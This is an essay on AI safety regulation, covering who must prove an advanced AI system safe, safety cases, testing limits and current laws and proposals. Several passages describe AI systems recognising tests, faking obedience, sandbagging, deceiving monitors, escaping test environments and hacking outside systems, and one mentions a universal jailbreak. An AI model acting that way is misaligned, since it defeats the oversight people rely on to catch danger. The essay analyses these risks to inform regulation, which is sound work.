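In an example with invented numbers, companies submit 100 systems, five of which are dangerous. Tests clearly show that 55 are safe and one is dangerous. The tests are inconclusive for the other 44, of which 40 are safe and four are dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, the regulator stops all 44, including the 40 safe ones. If the regulator has to prove danger, all 44 go ahead, including the four dangerous ones. Putting the burden on developers is better if allowing a dangerous system does more than ten times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

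The standard of proof also depends on how the harm of allowing a dangerous system compares with the harm of stopping a safe one. The graver the possible harm, the lower the chance of it that people should accept. If allowing a dangerous system does 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the regulator should allow a system only when the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 per cent. If it does a million times as much harm, the limit is about one in a million. Changing the burden or standard of proof reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas better tests can reduce both.

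### Reasons to put the burden on developers

One reason to make developers prove that an AGI is safe is that the stakes are unequal. Delaying a safe AGI by a year would lose a year of its benefits, which on Bostrom's assumptions could include millions of lives, but allowing a dangerous one could kill eight billion people. This argument has little force for a system that can do only limited harm, such as giving bad tax advice.

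Developers also have the best access to the evidence. They know how they trained a system, and they can examine its internal workings and watch how it behaves inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outside scientists struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because companies know so much more. If the public had to prove danger, a company could protect its product by not looking for problems. Putting the burden of proof on the company gives it a reason to look, because inconclusive evidence would then count against it.

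*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies similar reasoning after harm has occurred. Under its proposal, a developer that keeps its methods closed would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its methods with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard. This approach could help a fraud victim who cannot inspect the model, but it might sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause, and it would come too late in the case of extinction.

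Developers also have reasons to overlook danger. Häggström thinks the heads of the leading companies cannot plead ignorance, because they have spoken publicly about the risk of extinction. He suggests four other explanations for why they continue: if they stop, someone else will build the technology; each thinks it important for their own company to get there first; they are confident they can handle the problem; and they face commercial pressure. He admits that guessing at other people's motives is risky. But the commercial pressure is real whatever the executives privately think, and it can affect safety work that the public never sees. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

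A company with these incentives will also tend to produce favourable evidence, so someone independent has to judge it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and this doubt did not count against release.

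Independent evaluators need checking too, since a company might choose friendly ones. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which ones are competent.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A developer that builds AGI imposes a risk on people who never accepted it. Häggström argued that giving each of them a veto would forbid almost any large project. But he also cited the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

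Häggström wants democratic consent instead, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue. In 2025 he thought voters had neither such elections nor enough understanding of the risk. He mentions polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, but by his own criteria a poll of poorly informed people cannot establish either consent or refusal.

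Placing the burden of proof on developers partly substitutes for individual consent. People who cannot individually refuse a risk can still require whoever imposes it to justify it to elected officials. This does not make the risk voluntary, and it does not help people in other countries, who did not elect those officials. Restricting AGI also affects people without their consent. A person with a fatal illness, for example, has not agreed to go without a cure that AGI might have found. The consent argument therefore supports making developers justify themselves to the public, but it cannot by itself determine how much risk the public should accept.

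### The model of drug approval

Drug approval settles all four questions. The company must produce the evidence, and it cannot sell the drug if that evidence is inconclusive. The law and the agency's guidance set the standard, and the agency decides whether the company has met it. Before Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, a company could sell a drug if officials did not respond to its application, so the public bore the risk of their silence.

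*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes similar approval for AI, in which developers would have to show that a system is safe through testing and threat analysis before marketing it. It describes drug development as a sequence of discovery, preclinical research, clinical research, agency review and monitoring after sale. AI regulators could copy this sequence by requiring separate evidence for training a system, using it internally, giving it to a few customers and releasing it widely. A developer would not need to prove at the start that the finished system was fit for wide release.

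The comparison is weaker for AGI in two ways. First, drug trials mainly endanger volunteers, but testing AGI might endanger people who know nothing about the test. Häggström points out that company staff have to use a model to test it. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, they are exposed before anyone knows this. Second, regulators can withdraw a harmful drug from pharmacies, but they could not recall an AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world.

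If AGI would cure diseases, its regulator will face the same criticism as the drug agency, because people can die when approval is slow. Aviation may be a less useful model, even though few people complain that aircraft regulators are too strict, because overcaution there mostly costs money.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

A regulator could make AI developers bear the burden of proof and still choose a standard that they can meet. Aircraft manufacturers can't prove that an airliner will never crash, but they obtain certificates by showing that the risk is acceptably low. Critics who object that requiring proof of safety bans AI, because nobody can prove an AI system safe, confuse the burden of proof (who must show that a system is safe) with the standard of proof (how much they must show).

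For AGI, however, the objection may hold for any standard strict enough to be useful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single project build AGI and show that its risks are acceptably low. It also concedes that it may be impossible to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before people can train one. If the necessary evidence can come only from a finished system, requiring it before training does amount to a ban.

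Dividing the approval into stages solves part of the problem. Before training, a developer could give evidence about containment, such as who can reach the system and what happens if it behaves strangely, and leave evidence about the system itself until later. This works only if the containment would hold against whatever the training produces. If nobody can show that it would, the rule leads to a pause until somebody can. The pause may be a large sacrifice, but a lack of evidence is no reason to think the system is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that knowing we are unable to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful.

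A regulator that sets a standard no developer can meet should still be open that this is in effect a ban. Calling it a licensing scheme would hide a decision that voters ought to be able to debate.

### Technologies that never had to pass

Another objection is that most technologies, including electricity, cars and the internet, were sold without anyone first having to prove they were safe. A general rule requiring such proof might have kept all three off the market. Thierer bases his case for permissionless innovation on this record.

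The makers of some products already have to prove that they are safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) mentions nuclear power, aviation and infant cribs. Governments often impose this requirement after accidents, as they did for drugs after thalidomide. Allowing electricity and cars without such proof at first was tolerable because people survived the early accidents and wrote rules afterwards. The case for requiring proof in advance therefore applies only to AI systems that could plausibly cause a disaster from which people could not recover. It gives no reason to require proof from the developer of a spelling checker, so a regulator needs some threshold of capability below which developers can release systems without first proving them safe.

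### Liberty and reasonable disagreement

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They add that explaining a policy matters most when its burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, restricting openly released models would require the people and companies who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

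The principle is sound when people's choices mainly affect themselves. A state should not close a church because officials think its doctrine is false. But a developer of AGI may endanger everyone else, and the belief that its system will not kill them is also a controversial one that reasonable people can reject. If the state lets the developer proceed, it puts those people at risk based on a belief they do not share. The principle gives no way to decide whose freedom to limit in that case.

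It also matters what one must believe to justify a restriction. Justifying a permanent ban might require believing that AGI will probably never be controllable, which many reasonable people reject. Justifying a licence requires believing only that the threat is credible and that the developer has not yet shown the system to be safe. That is much harder to reject, though a reasonable person still could.

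Their principle therefore supports dividing the burden. Before demanding anything, the state should have to show that a class of systems poses a credible threat of catastrophe and publish its reasons. The developer should then have to show that a particular system in that class is safe enough. The harsher the remedy, the more the state would have to prove. Developers should be able to appeal the decision, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the procedures built into approval schemes can protect them in this way.

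### What developers would have to show

Wasil and colleagues call their proposal affirmative safety. Regulators would name categories of risk and set an acceptable limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The proposal's illustrative limits are one in 1,000 for an economic shock, one in 10,000 for a serious threat from misinformation, and one in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control that could end in human extinction.

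The limit for loss of control is the same as for a major national security threat from AI-enabled hacking, although extinction would be far worse. The list also doesn't specify what period the limits cover or whether each applies to one developer or to all developers. Those details matter when risks add up over many releases.

Developers could offer three kinds of technical evidence:

- Behavioural evidence comes from a system's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice trains an AI system on a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice.
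- Cognitive evidence comes from a system's internal workings. A regulator might give developers 100 models that produce identical outputs, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and ask the developers to pick those out.
- Developmental evidence comes from how people built the system, for instance a mathematical guarantee about the training process.

Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about the company, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans. They conceded in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen the case that a system is safe.

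### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for writing one about AI, which a company might follow if it wanted to let thousands of AI agents do research on its computers.

1. The company describes the whole arrangement, including the agents, the software that monitors them and the staff who review alerts, and says where and for how long it will operate.
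2. It turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server or helping someone build a biological weapon.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves cannot steal the model.
4. It divides the arrangement into smaller parts, such as one agent together with its monitor.
5. It argues that each part is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes alone.
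6. It argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause them together, for instance by agents cooperating to deceive their monitors.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that could support these claims. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. To support it, testers train the system on tasks it would have to do to cause any catastrophe and show that it still fails. A control argument is that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the system even if it might be dangerous when left alone. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe.

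Inability arguments are the easiest to test but will not work for a system as capable as AGI. Control arguments get harder to make as systems become better at evading restrictions. Trustworthiness arguments have to rule out that a system is behaving well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave, which Clymer and colleagues think will probably require fundamental advances in research. Deference arguments have the same difficulty, because someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy. None of the 16 example arguments that Clymer and colleagues rate gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

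They recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" opposing the safety case, so that the review works like a trial. They base this on the Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts debate the evidence, often in public, and then vote. Auditors would keep checking the system after approval, and the regulator would revoke that approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

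### What safety engineers object to

British industry has used safety cases since 1965, beginning with nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have adopted the name but not much of the method. In engineering, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Safety cases for AI mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests on careful decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one part of the evidence. An AI developer that looks for faults only at the end has to argue that the model is safe because nobody found any.

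Feakins and colleagues propose that developers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the remaining risk, and record who accepted what was left and why. For biological weapons, developers might consider which information goes into the training data before relying on a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The researchers warn that without such a process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

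This criticism is persuasive, and it strengthens the argument for approval in stages. Their objection to risk cases is weaker. They say that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also note that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want both. An opponent who argues the risk case is especially useful when the developer knows far more than the regulator.

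British safety regulation also uses a principle called ALARP, under which people reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues recognise that this test is hard to apply to extinction, because the harm is so large that even a negligible chance of it seems to justify unlimited precautions. ALARP also sets the effort required of developers, but even their best efforts might leave a risk that nobody should accept.

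*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds a more recent worry. Companies work in a hurry and increasingly use AI to write their documents, so a polished safety case no longer shows that anybody understands the system. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system should sign a statement of what they do and do not understand. Assessors could then test whether that person can explain the safety argument, predict what would follow from a change, and revise the argument when challenged. The proposal has only been tried out so far, and nobody has checked whether such tests measure understanding well.

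There may not yet be much to assess. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that AI companies make no structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks producing more evidence is more urgent than checking companies' current claims, and wants outside investigators to study the risk as an open scientific problem.

### How much testing can prove

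Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials that a system at the limit would have a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is probably below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 such trials, and one in a million takes three million. A single failure raises the last figure to about 4.7 million.

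An AI system might carry out a billion tasks in use. To keep the total chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000, the failure rate per task would have to be below one in 100 trillion. Demonstrating that would take 300 trillion trials without a failure, which is more than nine years of testing even at a million trials a second.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a system recognises 99 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only one trial in a hundred is then evidence of how it behaves in use, and three million clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. If the system recognises every test, a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate. Testers would also have to know how often the system recognises tests, and they cannot rely on its behaviour to find out.

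Häggström calls testing for deception circular, since a test can detect it only if the system is not already deceiving the testers. He cites experiments in which models faked obedience or hid their abilities. He also notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, so testers cannot expect to think of every situation that matters. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests mean that a system is safe or that training has taught it to do well on the tests.

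To show that a rare but disastrous failure is unlikely enough, engineers combine tests with an understanding of why the parts work and what would make them fail. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on earlier flights without causing an accident, and Feynman warned that this did not guarantee the safety of later flights unless engineers completely understood the problem. Behavioural tests could reveal that an AGI system is dangerous, but showing that it is safe enough would also require better cognitive and developmental evidence than anyone yet has.

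### Survival stories

Philosophers have tried to shift the burden in the argument about extinction as well. Critics of AI risk usually ask pessimists to explain exactly how AI would kill everyone, then call the explanation speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask optimists to explain how humanity will survive. They describe four possibilities:

- Technical plateau. Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
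- Cultural plateau. Humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- Alignment. People build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story has its own difficulty. Progress and investment in AI make a technical plateau doubtful. A ban needs worldwide agreement among rivals who all want the benefits. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and people will try to control them, so the systems' goals may conflict with human ones. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, while AI keeps improving.

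Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of coming true given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it falls to one in 10,000, and at 10 per cent each, it rises to about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out a significant risk. Whether that is so depends on how large a risk counts as significant. Bringing the risk below 1 per cent takes about 68 per cent confidence in each story, which is not obviously unreasonable, while bringing it below one in 100,000 takes about 94 per cent.

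The method can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that they may have missed some ways to survive, so their figure is an upper bound. For example, well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones. Adding that as a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the risk. But Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that when someone has no idea how reliable the layers of protection are, the way the layers relate to one another makes the risk higher than it first appears. Vredenburgh adds that a technical plateau would not protect people from accumulative risk, because weaker AI could still make society fragile.

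In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they claimed only to give reasons for being less confident in alignment, not to prove that such conflict would occur. They say that countries with conflicting goals often live in peace partly because each can hurt the other, and that people might have no way to deter a superintelligence.

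The start-up Mechanize puts the burden of proof back on pessimists in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It criticises the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and vague theoretical arguments instead of a theory that data could refute. It is fair to ask for such a theory from anyone who is nearly certain of extinction, but someone who is nearly certain of survival should offer an equally testable one. A regulator deciding on a licence need not be certain of either outcome.

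Asking optimists for survival stories makes them say what they are relying on, though it adds no evidence. A developer's licence application can then address that reliance. A developer who says its system is too weak to be dangerous needs an inability argument, one who relies on oversight needs a control argument, and one who relies on alignment needs a trustworthiness argument. A developer that intends to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity cannot count on either plateau, because its own success would mean that both had failed. That leaves only alignment and oversight. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk is 25 per cent. Meeting a limit of one in 100,000 would require about 99.7 per cent confidence in each.

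## Where laws and current proposals put the burden

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to prove that a new general-purpose model is safe before releasing it. The laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers to assess dangers, publish their policies, report accidents or hire auditors. Several proposals would go much further, and one would place the burden of proof on the government.

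### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not contain the phrase "precautionary principle", though commentators often describe the Act as an application of it. Article 3 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. That definition suits cases with known probabilities better than the uncertain cases the principle was meant for.

The rules that matter most for AGI cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must substantiate the argument, and the Commission may reject it. The developer therefore bears a burden of proof, but only on whether extra duties apply.

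Article 55 lists those duties. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", which sounds more demanding than the "reasonable grounds for concern" in its 2000 Communication. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

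The precautionary principle does appear in the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Companies that sign the Code recognise that the principle is important for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why. This is close to a safety case, except that the company sets the criteria and makes the decision.

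LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code is voluntary, although the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to it. Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. The common claim is therefore true of the Code but only loosely true of the Act. Under the Act, regulators can intervene before a disaster, but developers don't have to satisfy them before releasing a model.

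### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the phrase "reasonable precaution", but its rules are mainly about disclosure. The rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

Such a developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and decides whether to release a model. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not specify what the results must be, how much risk is acceptable or what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

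A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised not to release a model after inconclusive tests could therefore drop the promise, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards.

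SB 53 places an explicit burden of proof on developers in one situation. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law sets no comparable test for the safety of the model.

Its harm condition is also narrow. A catastrophic risk must be a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers decisive risk but leaves out most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

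The reporting rules have a similar gap. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes incidents in which unreleased models escaped isolated test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In one, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below the catastrophic level, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so a successful break-in might not have to be reported. The EU's guidelines, which are not binding either, do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

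New York's law copies much of California's. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. It also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but no safety information, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration had opened and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

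New York and California both considered a stronger rule. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar prohibition. Even those bills would mostly have left officials to prove in court that a developer had broken the rule.

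Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same fee whatever the audit finds. According to Cooley (2026), companies will have to show that their safety processes are "actually operating as intended".

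An audit of this kind checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so the developer bears the burden of proving compliance, not safety. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year while building a dangerous model. The audits are still useful, because without them outsiders have only the company's word that it follows its own rules. The penalty for operating without the required disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

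No state requires developers to publish safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that a company building a product on someone else's model would benefit from a safety case, but that developers do not currently provide them.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack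 or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft's thresholds of harm match California's, but its evidence condition is stricter. California's law covers "foreseeable and material" risks, while the draft would let the government act only on risks that are foreseeable and imminent. Suppose evaluators find that a model hides its plans from its monitors but can't yet survive outside its developer's computers. The danger is material, since the next version might be able to, but it is hard to call it imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, a court might have only days to respond.

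Anthropic's draft AI bill would put the burden of proof on the Commerce Department, which would have to petition a federal court to block a model. If the evidence was inconclusive, the release would go ahead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

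Proving that a model is dangerous is also difficult. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that one that can is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether novices do better with the model's help. Officials could use the results as evidence in court. Loss of control has no obvious equivalent, because a conclusive test would require letting the system escape.

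The best argument for the draft is that officials could misuse a power to block models, for example by calling a developer's products unsafe because they dislike the developer. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. But a law could protect developers from such abuse without putting the burden of proof on the government, by letting them appeal refusals to a court, as drug manufacturers can.

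The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. Hashim prefers this bill to Anthropic's draft because it sets standards for evaluators, while the draft would let them certify themselves. He thinks the draft is better on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Both bills would override much of the three state laws. Anthropic has said its draft's wording on this point was "not precise enough" and will be rewritten.

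### Proposals to stop until safety is shown

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, takes the opposite position on the burden of proof. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle that uses a pause as its remedy.

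The Statement is only a few lines long and does not set a standard of proof. Nobody has defined how broad the consensus must be. Confidence in safety among 90 per cent of researchers might count as broad, but a 10 per cent chance that the dissenters were right would be far above any limit on risk discussed earlier. The second condition, public support, is close to the democratic consent that Häggström wants. It differs from the first condition, which is about safety, because the public could reasonably refuse a safe superintelligence for other reasons.

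Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, call for a stricter treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The limit depends on hardware, so a developer could not avoid it with good test results. They propose it because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and they think nobody is close to being able to show that a superintelligence would be safe. They accept that governments must be prepared to destroy a data centre in a country that defies the treaty, even at the risk of war.

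MIRI's researchers have drafted a more detailed version in the agreement on premature superintelligence mentioned earlier. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The halt is meant to last until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves more room for development. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which also reviews earlier proposals, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under the treaty, government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it as algorithms became more efficient. They would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and could require a safety case. Accredited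 private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

The treaty's central provision is that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. That puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the next sentence requires governments to pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The two sentences agree when the evidence is clear, but when it is inconclusive, the institutes have neither been convinced that the model is safe nor determined that it is dangerous, and the treaty does not specify whether work must stop. This would be the most important gap to close in a redraft.

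Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If developers bear the burden of proof and the standard is strict, the treaty might therefore stop all work above the threshold until testing improves.

### Limits between companies, a compact and a lawsuit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but the companies' agreement would determine what counts as adequate and who decides.

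The proposal also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8. Lower scores mean better predictions, so an agreed limit would be a score that no company may go below without showing its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at long projects without improving its predictions of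 ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

Kaplan's criticism concerns the proposal's choice of measure, which could be replaced while keeping the rest. Companies might instead measure how long a task a system can complete unaided, or test directly for hacking and deception. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a company can also game them by making a system underperform, and a system that recognises tests might underperform on its own.

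Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The principle that humans must always keep control of AI suggests that someone should have to demonstrate control, but no agreed text specifies who, or what happens if they cannot.

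On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

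The nonprofits want one of the strongest remedies available, but they bear the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that its claims are more likely true than not. The executives' warnings help to show that the threat is credible, but not that building AI is an unfair business practice or that the nonprofits have suffered the kind of loss that lets them sue. A court could therefore dismiss the case even if it accepted that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent.

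### The instruments compared

The table gives the position when a developer, or whoever else has the burden, fails to show what the instrument requires.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If they fail to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer: that it assesses and reduces systemic risks | European Commission | The Code, or other adequate means | Fine; the Commission may restrict or recall the model |
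| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Developer: what its safety policy is and what its assessments found | The public and a state agency | The developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million; release can go ahead |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus owners and contacts | The public and a state agency | The developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
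| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Auditor, state officials and the public | Substantial compliance with its framework | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Anyone who wants to lift the ban: safety, control and public support | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong support | The ban continues |
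| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Owning more than about eight advanced chips | Owner: that the chips are under monitoring | International monitors | Full compliance | Shutdown, by force if necessary |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a threshold that the institutes set | Developer: that the risk is acceptable | AI safety institutes | The institutes are convinced | A pause, on the stricter reading |
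| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department: that the risk exists | Federal court | No deference to the department | The model stays available |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Ability beyond an agreed limit | Developer: adequate safeguards | Left to the companies' agreement | Left to the companies' agreement | The company stays within the limit |
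| Manchester Compact | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | No legal effect |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | The companies' present work | Plaintiffs: that the work is unlawful | Court in San Francisco | More likely than not | Development continues |
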